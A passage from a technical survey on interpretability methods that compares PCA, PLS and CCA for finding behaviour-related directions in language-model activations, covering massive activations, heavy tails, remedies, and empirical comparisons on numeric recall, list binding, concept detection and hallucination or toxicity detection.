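### Differences between tokens, layers and models

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a middle layer's activations the first principal component explains after centring. They used Wikipedia text in sequences of up to 128 tokens.

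| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Leaving out the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps in Pythia and Qwen. It also fails in Llama if the researcher turns off the start marker that the tokenizer normally adds; the first component then still holds 91% of the variance. Filtering out unusually long activation vectors is more dependable. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every activation more than five times as long as the median. These made up only 0.8% of the activations, but removing them cut the first component's share of the variance at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%.

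How unevenly the variance is spread also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, the first component holds 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 59% at layer 2 and 91% to 93% from layer 3 to layer 7. It holds 64% at the last layer, but only 6% after the normalisation that follows. In versions of the model with random weights, the share stays near 4% or 5% throughout, so the concentration comes from training.

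Using activations from the last token of each prompt avoids most massive activations, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that these also appear on delimiters. If some prompts end in a delimiter and others don't, the direction of greatest variance in the dataset could reflect only that difference.

Mean pooling can make a dimension mostly measure prompt length, which often correlates with behaviour. If the first token has a value of 400 in that dimension and the others are near zero, the average is about 20 for a prompt of 20 tokens and about 10 for a prompt of 40.

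Studies that sample different tokens can find very different activation sizes and variances in the same model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, probably because the Llama sample did not include the beginning-of-sequence token. In models with large values in the middle layers, one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models without them need hundreds.

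Variance may be less uneven in newer architectures. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) found that a gate that scales the output of the attention mechanism spreads variance over more directions. Earlier work had found that the gate cuts the attention paid to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the developers of Qwen3-Next adopted it. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a change that did not work. Its models, of 160 and 290 million parameters, had a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the outlier reappeared in that channel. A researcher therefore has to check each model and layer, which takes one PCA on unlabelled activations.

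### Uneven variance among ordinary tokens

Removing the massive activations still leaves the variance uneven. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal component then holds 2.9% of the variance, more than 100 times the 0.024% that each direction would hold if the variance were spread equally across the model's 4,096 dimensions.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured activations at the last token of each prompt in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda removed the direction of the token that the model was about to predict, then applied PCA and computed the participation ratio of the leading components. This ratio is (Σsᵢ)²/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is the variance of the i-th component, and it equals k if k components have the same variance and the rest have none. In the instruction-tuned models, it was about 4 for prompts with one-token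 answers and about 14 for open-ended prompts. Neither figure grew with the width of the model.

The number of directions that vary depends more on the prompts than on the activation dimension d. A narrow set of prompts makes it easier for PCA to find the directions related to the behaviour, because fewer unrelated directions have high variance. But 200 similar prompts show little of the nuisance variation in other text.

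Activation variance can remain uneven after layer normalisation. Normalisation fixes the length of each token's vector, but dimensions can still vary together across tokens. It also applies to the input of each block, while the residual stream keeps its original scale. Even after the final normalisation in Pythia-160M, the first component holds 6% of the variance, about 46 times an equal share. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) argue instead in *EigenTrack* that layer normalisation leaves activations roughly centred and weakly correlated across dimensions, so that random noise is a good model of their variance. The noise model is a useful baseline for detecting structure, which is how they use it, but it is a poor guide to how many labels a study needs.

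A slowly decaying spectrum is more realistic. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits a power law to the variances of activations inside feed-forward blocks, with the k-th largest variance proportional to k^(−α). If the residual stream had 4,096 dimensions and such a spectrum with α = 1, the first component would hold 11% of the variance, the first ten together would hold 33%, and the participation ratio would be 48.

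PLS works better when the activations vary more along the behaviour's direction. Suppose a behaviour score has a correlation of 0.5 with one principal component and none with the others, and the researcher has 200 labels. The cosine between the PLS direction and the true direction is 0.92 if the behaviour lies along the first component, 0.60 for the tenth, 0.23 for the hundredth and 0.07 for the thousandth. CCA would find all four directions equally easily if there were enough data for whitening.

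A model can depend heavily on low-variance directions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the top 256 principal components in blocks 3 to 8 preserved about 99.9% of the variance, yet perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) was 145. With 8 components, it was 3,441. The paper also used CCA to find the directions at block 15 of Mistral that best correlate with the output of block 31. The top 128 of these overlapped by only 4% with the top 128 principal components, compared with about 3% for two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions, so variance barely predicted which directions correlated with the later output.

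Guda makes a similar argument using angles. The predicted token's direction was on average 84° to 87° from the main axes of variance, depending on the prompts. This makes it hard for PCA to find. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 89° from any given axis, so the angles do not show that the model separates the predicted token's direction from the high-variance directions.

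### How much variance truth directions hold

Whether PCA finds a behaviour's direction depends on how much of the activation variance the behaviour accounts for. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this for true and false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a logistic regression on last-token activations at layer 25 and used its weights as the truth direction. They then found the direction of greatest variance among those orthogonal to it.

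| Statements | Truth direction | Largest orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|
| City is in a country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| City is not in a country | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two such facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Count over 2 cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Count over 5 cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Two counts over 6 cities | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| Arithmetic, 1 operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic, 2 operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
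| Arithmetic, 3 operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |
| Mean | 7.5% | 26.9% |

The truth direction had more variance than every orthogonal direction in only two of the nine tasks, the negated facts and the joined facts. In those two, the first principal component would probably contain a good deal of the truth direction. In the arithmetic tasks, another direction had 30 to 60 times as much variance as the truth direction, so the first component would be almost useless for finding truth. Part of the reason is that the model barely separates true from false in the hardest tasks, which leaves little for any method to find.

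These shares also give a rough idea of how many labels PLS needs. Let f be the share of the total variance along the true PLS direction, and r the correlation of its projections with the score. The formula for the PLS cosine then becomes

cos² = nfr²/(nfr² + 1).

The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions. For simple facts about cities, f is about 0.17, so if r is 0.9, about 31 labels give a cosine of 0.9. If f is 0.01 and r is 0.5, reaching the same cosine takes about 1,700 labels.

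In the invented case with 4,096 dimensions and class means 4 apart, f is 0.12%. The truth directions hold between 4 and 240 times that share, so the invented case understates f for behaviours as clear as these. The estimate is still rough. It may be too low for PLS, because Poulis and colleagues measured variance along a filter, and the PLS direction always has at least as much variance as the CCA filter. But their statements came from a few templates, and more varied prompts would add nuisance variation and lower f.

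### One irrelevant dimension with a variance of 10,000

To see what a massive activation does, suppose the invented case has one more dimension, with a variance of 10,000 and no relation to the behaviour. That variance is realistic, because a value of 400 in one token out of 128 gives a variance of about 1,200, and a value of 8,000 gives about 500,000.

PCA's first component is the outlier dimension at any sample size. With 2,000 examples, its second component aligns with the behaviour's direction, with a cosine of 0.76.

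PLS becomes less accurate because its error grows with the total variance. The outlier adds 4 × 10,000/n to the squared length of the error in the difference in means, which was 4 × 4,096/n. The cosine with the true direction falls from 0.81 to about 0.60 at n = 2,000, and from 0.40 to about 0.23 at n = 200. The exact figure varies between samples because the added error comes from a single dimension. With 2,000 examples, the cosine is still 0.81 if the two groups happen to have the same mean in that dimension, and about 0.39 if their means differ by twice the standard error.

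Detection is far worse than you would expect from the cosine, because the outlier has a standard deviation of 100 and dominates the projections. The table gives typical values, with accuracy again calculated for a threshold halfway between the class means.

| Method | Cosine, n = 200 | Accuracy, n = 200 | Cosine, n = 2,000 | Accuracy, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLS, no outlier | 0.40 | 79% | 0.81 | 95% |
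| PLS, with outlier | 0.23 | 50% | 0.60 | 51% |
| PLS, outlier dropped or standardised | 0.40 | 79% | 0.81 | 95% |
| PCA, with outlier | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| PCA, outlier dropped | 0 | 50% | 0.76 | 94% |
| Ridge CCA (λ = 10), with outlier | 0.40 | 77% | 0.81 | 95% |

Removing one of the 4,097 dimensions raises the accuracy of PLS from 51% to 95%. A researcher who saw only the 51% might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the behaviour.

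CCA does not have this problem once n is well above d, because rescaling a dimension leaves CCA's projections unchanged. With PLS, multiplying a dimension by 100 also multiplies its weight by 100, so its contribution to the projections grows by a factor of 10,000. With 20,000 examples, CCA has a cosine of 0.87 and an accuracy of 96%, with or without the outlier. PLS with the outlier has a higher cosine, 0.92, but an accuracy of only 52%.

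Ridge CCA lies between CCA and PLS because it adds a constant λ to the variances. In this example, any λ far below 10,000 shrinks the outlier's weight, since the outlier's variance is large enough to estimate well even from 200 examples. With 200 examples and λ = 1,000, the cosine is still 0.40 but the accuracy drops to 52%. Because λ has the same units as the variances, a value that worked at one layer may fail at another where the activations are larger. Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out examples is safer than choosing it by the similarity of the directions.

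### Heavy tails

Even ordinary activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution. *DartQuant* (2025) sampled activations from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that, apart from a few outliers, they were close to a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak and long tails. The usual measure of tail weight is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values, which is 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for a Laplace distribution. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports kurtosis above 30 in Qwen2.5, especially in the attention projections, and below 10 in models with a simpler form of attention.

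Heavy tails hurt PCA and CCA more directly than they hurt PLS. For a yes/no label, PLS uses the difference in mean activations between the two classes. For a given sample size, the error in that difference depends only on the variances, so PLS needs no more data than it would if the activations were normal with the same variances. PCA and CCA also have to estimate the variances. The relative error in a sample variance is about √((κ − 1)/n), where κ is the kurtosis and n is the number of examples. With 200 examples, this is 10% for a normal distribution, 16% for a Laplace distribution and 38% for a kurtosis of 30. A few extreme prompts can therefore create a principal component that would not appear in a new sample.

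### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token, special tokens and unusually long activations, which loses little if the behaviour concerns ordinary text. But the resulting direction should not be used on the excluded tokens. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a small set of learned directions, on data without extreme activations. In GPT-2, these autoencoders did about as well as usual on ordinary tokens, but their error on all tokens together was larger than the total variance.

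**Centring.** Some dimensions have a large value on every token. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measures this offset by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. γ is below 1 in GPT-2 and about 15 in AlphaFold3, a protein model. Without centring, the mean accounts for γ²/(1 + γ²) of the total squared length, which is half when γ = 1.

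An offset like this can dominate the first component of uncentred PCA. PLS avoids the problem if the researcher centres either the activations or the scores. If neither is centred, PLS returns σ + ȳμ, where ȳ is the average score and μ is the mean activation. In the invented case with 0/1 labels and γ = 1, σ has length 1 and ȳμ has length 32, so the result is almost entirely the offset. Centring has almost no downside, except for paired differences, where it removes the shift that PCA is supposed to find. It also doesn't fix values that are massive on only a few tokens.

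Standardising, which divides each dimension by its standard deviation, works well for massive activations because they lie in a few individual dimensions. But it gives nearly constant dimensions the same weight as informative ones. It can also hide the ordinary variation in a dimension that has a few extreme values. If 1% of tokens have a value of 400 in some dimension, its standard deviation is about 40, and ordinary variation with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.025. Excluding the extreme tokens first avoids this.

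Standardising improves the filter but not the pattern. PLS on standardised activations returns D⁻¹σ, where D is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations. As a filter for the original activations, this becomes D⁻²σ, which puts almost no weight on the outlier. As a pattern, it becomes DD⁻¹σ = σ, the original difference in means, which still includes the outlier's error. A researcher who wants to add the direction to activations should set the outlier's entry to zero rather than standardise.

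**Clipping and rank transforms.** Clipping limits every value to within, say, five typical deviations of the median, and a rank transform replaces each value with its rank among the examples. Both reduce the influence of extreme values without discarding any examples. But both are nonlinear, so the result is not a direction in the original activation space. The researcher must transform new activations the same way before projecting them, and has no exact vector to add when steering. CCA also relies on cancelling noise between dimensions, and rank transforms can disrupt this because subtracting two ranks does not give the rank of the difference between the original values.

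**Whitening with shrinkage** is another name for ridge CCA, and its penalty needs careful choice when one component has a huge variance. Delisle and Tan whitened the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B after adding a constant equal to 0.01% of the largest variance. Because the first component holds 99.9% of the variance, this constant was more than 200 times the average variance of the other directions. The procedure shrank the first component and left most of the rest almost unwhitened. In their reconstruction tests, it lowered the error in the other directions by 39%, compared with 38% for removing the first component. A researcher who wants real whitening should deal with the massive activations before choosing the penalty.

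A researcher can run PCA on neutral text, project the top components out of the labelled activations, and then apply PLS. Removing one component is often enough. When Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M from different random starting points, only 4% of the 50 most important learned directions recurred. After they removed one principal component from the activations, 86% recurred, and removing up to 50 components gave between 74% and 90%.

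Removing components risks discarding part of the behaviour. Delisle and Tan also predicted properties of the models' outputs from activations with and without the first component. When they predicted the uncertainty of the next-token prediction, removing the component changed R² by about 0.05 or less in seven of eight models and raised it from 0.62 to 0.78 in the eighth, Llama-3.1-8B. But in that same model, R² for surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a token was, fell from 0.55 to 0.19. The component mainly marks the first token, and the token that follows is probably unusually hard to predict. Removing many components is riskier still for a behaviour like the truth of simple facts, which can account for more than 10% of the variance.

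The discussion above applies only to copies of the activations. Deleting the component inside the running model can make its predictions much worse, because the model uses that component. When Delisle and Tan replaced it with its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same to a random direction barely changed the loss.

### Rare behaviours and extreme scores

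Behaviour scores can be as uneven as activations. If only 1% of responses show a behaviour, 2,000 labelled examples contain 20 with it and 1,980 without. The error in the difference in means has a variance of 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ in each dimension, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples with and without the behaviour, so almost all of it comes from the smaller group. In the invented case without the outlier, these 2,000 examples give a cosine of 0.27, and adding any number of examples without the behaviour would leave it there. A balanced set of 200 gives 0.40, and matching that at a rate of 1% would take about 5,050 labels.

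Searching for prompts that produce the behaviour is therefore worthwhile, provided they do not all share a topic. The extra examples without the behaviour still help to estimate the covariance matrix for CCA.

PLS also gives rare behaviours too little weight when it handles several yes/no scores at once. The length of each score's covariance vector is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples with the behaviour. The vector for a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time is therefore 25 times shorter than for one that occurs half the time and shifts the activations equally. Standardising the scores reduces the gap to a factor of 5, but the common behaviour still dominates the first direction. Running PLS separately for each score avoids the problem.

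Graded scores can have extreme values, for example when the score is a number the model outputs or the length of its answer. PLS weights each activation by how far its score is from the average. Suppose 199 scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the 200th is 50. With 4,096 dimensions of equal noise, the PLS direction has a cosine of about 0.96 with the activation of that one example, so it is in effect a direction for a single prompt. CCA and ridge CCA start from the same covariance vector, so whitening the activations does not solve this.

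Replacing the scores with their ranks lowers that cosine to about 0.12. Taking logarithms changes the scores less drastically and often suits numbers and lengths. Both lose information if the extreme score is real. A response that shifts the activations fifty times as far as usual would be the most informative example in the dataset, and ranking would discard most of that information. Such a large shift is unlikely if the score is just a large number in the output, because a model does not need activations a thousand times longer to write 1,000 instead of 1. Computing the direction with and without the most extreme examples shows how much it depends on them.

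## Predicting behaviour from activations: direct comparisons

Few studies have run PCA and PLS on the same activations with the same scores, and their results differ. PLS needed far fewer components than PCA to predict the birth years a model gives for well-known people. The two methods tied at predicting an item's place in a list, and in most models PCA was slightly better at putting numbers in order. Studies with yes/no labels usually compare PCA with the difference in means, which is one-component PLS, or with linear probes, which behave much like ridge CCA.

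### Numbers that a model recalls

The clearest result in favour of PLS comes from Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", covering six numeric properties with 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They recorded the 5,120-dimensional activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. The score was the number in the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

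They then predicted the scores from a growing number of PLS components. The table gives the best R² for each property and the number of components needed to reach all or a given share of it.

| Property | Best R² | Components for the best R² | For 95% of it | For 80% of it | For 50% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
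| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Regression on principal components improved much more slowly than PLS. According to Heinzerling and Inui, the subspaces that earlier researchers had found with PCA had 50 to 100 dimensions, compared with 2 to 17 for PLS.

With 1,000 examples in 5,120 dimensions, PLS can fit any scores on its training data if it uses enough components. Heinzerling and Inui therefore ran controls with shuffled answers or with random vectors in place of the activations, and PLS found no predictive subspace in either case. They probably also measured R² on held-out examples, because the R² values in the table peak and then fall, while R² on the training data never falls as PLS adds components.

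A linear prediction of a single score always projects the activations onto one vector, whether the researcher builds that vector from seven PLS components or 100 principal components. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that numeric properties occupy a subspace with a few dimensions, though more than one, but the seven components for birth year show how far PLS had to move from its starting point, the covariance vector σ. They do not show that the model stores birth years in seven dimensions.

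The first PLS component alone was a mediocre detector of birth year. Its R² was between 0.46 and 0.55, at least 50% but less than 60% of the best R², so its projections had a correlation of about 0.7 with the model's answers, compared with about 0.95 for the seven-component prediction. Much of the success of PLS here came from the later components, which turn the first component's pattern into something closer to a filter.

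The slow PCA curve is strong evidence against using the first principal component as the birth-year direction, but only weak evidence against using PCA to reduce the dimensions before a regression. A researcher with 1,000 labels can comfortably run a regression on 50 or 100 principal components, since that leaves at least ten labels for each.

### Changing the numbers in the answers

Heinzerling and Inui also tested whether the PLS directions influence the answers. They shifted the activations of 100 held-out people or places along a PLS direction, in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens, and varied the size of the shift in 80 steps. They computed the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the number in the answer. This correlation is 1 if the number rises with every increase in the shift.

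The average rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation had by far the worst R² of the six properties but responded very well to the pushes, so prediction accuracy was a poor guide to how well the pushes controlled the answers. The answers also changed unevenly. Pushing along the first population direction took the stated population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the world's population.

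The first PLS component was not always the most effective. For Karl Popper, moving activations along the first component gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the birth year the model stated, while the fifth gave 0.98. This result covers only one person, but it is a reason to test several components before choosing one for an intervention.

The directions were not very specific either. Pushing activations along a birth-year direction also changed the death years the model stated, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Averaged over properties, the correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others in Llama 2 13B, and 0.65 and 0.53 in the smaller Llama 2 7B. Some spillover is reasonable, because people born later tend to die later. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a shared direction for large and small numbers in general. PLS with a single score cannot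 separate such a direction from a birth-year direction, because both covary with birth year.

Later in 2024, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues tested in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* whether models use the same kind of direction to compare two people or places, as in "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They used activations only from comparison prompts that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. Five PLS components predicted birth year, death year and latitude with an R² above 0.8. The result for birth year also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

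El-Shangiti and colleagues then moved the second name's activation along the first PLS component and counted how often the yes/no answer changed. For birth and death years, it changed clearly more often than when they moved the activation in a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude the gap was small, though the model had answered only 56% of the latitude comparisons correctly before the intervention, barely better than guessing. The count includes every changed answer, even those that don't fit the direction of the move. They did not compare PLS with PCA, so their results support using PLS but don't show that it was necessary.

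### A task on which PCA and PLS tied

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that PCA did as well as PLS. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of the contents of seven boxes, beginning, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by "Box Z contains the". To answer correctly, the model has to track which object is in which box. The score was the box's place in the list, from 0 to 6, and the activation came from the box's letter in the final phrase.

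The first principal component and the first PLS component each predicted the box's place almost perfectly. Dai and colleagues therefore used PCA for the rest of the study. As they moved the activation for the first box along the first principal component, the model named the object from the second box, then the third, and so on, though it sometimes repeated or skipped an object.

A box later in the list is also further from the start of the text, so the component could have reflected position in the text rather than place in the list. To check, Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of various lengths before the list. Projections onto the component still correlated strongly with the box's place in the list, but almost not at all with the length of the filler.

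### The spacing of numbers

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reached different conclusions with PCA and PLS in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They gave models prompts in which several numbers were each repeated after an equals sign. Each prompt ended with a number and an equals sign for the model to complete, and they recorded the activation at that last equals sign. The numbers came from groups around powers of ten, such as 100 and 1,000.

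They projected the activations onto one PCA or PLS component and measured the rank correlation between the projections and the numbers. They also measured β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows from one power of ten to the next. The projections are spaced like the numbers themselves when β is 10, and like the numbers' logarithms when β is 1.

| Model | Rank correlation, PCA | Rank correlation, PLS | β, PCA | β, PLS |
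|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that PLS predicts better but distorts the spacing, which PCA preserves. Their evidence that PLS predicts better is weak. They measure fit by the share of variance explained, but this is variance in the activations for PCA and in the numbers for PLS, so the two can't be compared. The rank correlations can be compared, and PCA's is higher in four of the six models. They also chose the layer separately for each method. In Llama 3.1 8B, PCA did badly at the layer where its first component explained the most variance, which suggests that explained variance is unreliable for choosing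 a layer.

The evidence for distortion is stronger, but part of it comes from the scores. PLS gives extreme scores the most weight. With four equal groups near 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the group near 10,000 gets half of the total weight, and the groups near 10 and 100 get almost the same weight as each other. Separating 10 from 100 therefore barely increases the covariance that PLS maximizes. Using the logarithms as scores would space the weights evenly, at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and would probably make the projections closer to logarithmic.

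If the groups' average activations lay on a straight line, projecting them onto any direction would give the same relative spacing. The large differences in β therefore suggest that the averages lie on a curve, although the differences between layers may also contribute. No single direction gives the true spacing along a curve.

Distances between whole activations avoid this problem because they don't depend on a chosen direction. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, averaged the activations for each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 over five sentences and measured the distances between the averages. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for differences between the numbers themselves. Logarithms fitted better in every layer tested of both Llama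 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and for durations and lengths as well as plain numbers. These results support the spacing found with PCA. Cacioli explains that linear probes can still recover the numbers because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

Larger numbers have more digits, so a component that appears to track size could partly track length. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated their analysis with random strings of letters, assigning larger values to longer strings. The PLS projections had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.93 with these arbitrary values, and PCA's reached 0.89 in two models, so length alone can produce what looks like a number line. Cacioli separated the effects of size and length and found that the logarithm accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in distance and the number of digits for 8% to 15%.

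In Cacioli's study, a ridge regression that predicted the logarithm from the activations reached a meaningless R² of 1.0 at every layer, because it had only 26 points in 4,096 dimensions. Cacioli therefore also required the first principal component of the averages to correlate with the logarithm at more than 0.8.

### Why PCA works on some prompts and fails on others

The difference comes mainly from how much else varies across the prompts. The box prompts share one template, so at the final box letter little varies except the letter and the box's place in the list. In the number prompts, the number is nearly the only thing that changes, and the first principal component explained 31% to 60% of the variance. Cacioli averaged over sentences, which removed most of the remaining nuisance variation. In each case, the researcher had made the target the largest source of variation before running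 PCA.

A thousand well-known people differ in nationality, profession, fame and the spelling of their names, and all of these affect the activation at the end of the name. Birth year is one influence among many, so there is no reason to expect it to dominate the first principal component. PLS can still find it because it looks for directions that covary with the scores.

PCA's success on a narrow set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on ordinary text. Someone who finds a clear first component with one template could add prompts on other topics and run PCA again. If the component disappears while the difference in means or the PLS direction stays the same, PCA was relying on the template to isolate the behaviour, which the other two methods do using labels.

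Inui co-authored four of these studies, all except Cacioli's. The birth-year and box studies share two authors and use similar methods, so differences in how the researchers analyse data are unlikely to explain their opposite results. But independent groups have done little to replicate the comparison between PCA and PLS.

### Detecting concepts in text

Tests with yes/no labels cover many more concepts, and in them PCA usually does much worse than the supervised methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025, *AXBENCH*) tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they computed a direction from 72 texts that a language model wrote to contain the concept and 72 negative examples. They then used the direction to detect the concept in new texts, including some that used a related word in a different sense.

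The table gives the average AUROC over four model layers. AUROC is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The other columns give F1 for layer 20 of the larger model. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that have the concept with the share of texts with the concept that are flagged.

| Method | AUROC | F1, half the texts positive | F1, about 1% positive |
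|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.750 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.908 | 0.728 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.518 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.700 | 0.074 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.695 | 0.038 |

When half the texts were positive, PCA did barely better than flagging every text, which gives an F1 of 0.667. When only 1% were positive, PCA was almost useless. The difference in means and the probe did not differ statistically significantly in AUROC, although they did not do equally well in steering.

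These results are less general than the number of concepts suggests. A classifier that used only word counts, not activations, reached 0.914. Many of the concepts are evidently easy to recognise from vocabulary, so the difference in means only had to find a large, obvious shift. This may explain why the difference in means matched the probe here, whereas the first PLS component predicted birth years much worse than the full regression did.

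The test also used PCA in unfavourable conditions. Wu and colleagues fitted it only to the texts that contained the concept, although using all the texts made no significant difference. They applied it to the activations of individual tokens, and Delisle and Tan showed that the first position and special tokens can dominate the first component in Gemma 2 2B. If such tokens stayed in the data, the first component may have reflected little else. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so unless labels fix it, a component that points the wrong way scores below 0.5 and lowers the average.

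Wu and colleagues paired activations at random for the results in the table, whereas Zou and colleagues used matched pairs for honesty. Random pairing does not cancel variation due to topic and wording, so the low score of 0.712 is weak evidence against PCA on well-matched pairs.

### Detecting hallucinations, harm and toxicity

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, compared PCA on differences with linear and logistic regression. Its main detection results do not include the difference in means. Linear regression represents CCA here, or ridge CCA if the regression has a penalty. The table gives F1 for the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

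| Benchmark | Linear regression | Logistic regression | PCA on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, hallucinated answers to questions | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.808 |
| HaluEval, directions transferred to general responses | 0.617 | 0.244 | 0.629 |
| FAVA, hallucinations | 0.603 | 0.235 | 0.320 |
| AgentHarm, harmful requests | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.667 |
| ToxicChat, toxic messages | 0.648 | 0.609 | 0.160 |
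| TruthGen, untruthful responses | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.850 |

Linear regression beat PCA on five of the six tests, narrowly on TruthGen and by a huge margin on ToxicChat. PCA did slightly better on the sixth, where directions learned from answers to questions were used to detect hallucinations in general responses. Its accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. A filter depends on cancelling the noise in its training data, so it can lose its advantage when new data contain different noise.

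F1 also depends on the threshold for flagging a text. Logistic regression may have had such a low F1 on the transferred test because its threshold didn't suit the new texts, even if its direction still separated them reasonably well. AUROC would have measured that separation without depending on a threshold.

PCA was even less reliable in other models. On AgentHarm, its F1 was 0.595 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.034 in Gemma 2 9B, while linear regression scored 0.669 and 0.684.

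Beaglehole and colleagues also combined layers by projecting the activations at each layer onto that layer's direction and training a second predictor on the projections. With linear regression at both stages, this improved F1 on five of the six tests in Llama 3.1 8B, including an increase from 0.617 to 0.711 on the transferred test. Researchers who compare methods at a single layer may therefore gain less from changing the method than they would from combining layers.

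Most of these labels describe text the model reads. A direction that detects toxic messages does not necessarily predict whether the model will write one.

### The difference in means and probe weights

The most extensive comparison between PLS-like and CCA-like vectors uses labels that depend on the model's own computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step. They copied the activation at each generated token into a second run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run then gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise.

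They trained logistic regression probes to predict this label on 25 tasks at three late layers of each model, for a total of 150 probes. They standardised the activations and chose the penalty on squared weights by cross-validation. On held-out questions, the average AUROC at the main layer was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Earlier tokens recovered the answer more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. However, control probes trained on labels shuffled within each position reached only 0.55 and 0.53.

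For each probe, Mehrafarin and Konstas converted the weights to the activations' original units and multiplied them by the covariance matrix to get the pattern. They also computed the difference in means between recovering and failed activations. The table gives median cosines.

| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference in means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pattern and probe weights | 0.30 | 0.23 |
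| Difference in means across training sets | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probe weights across training sets | 0.82 | 0.84 |

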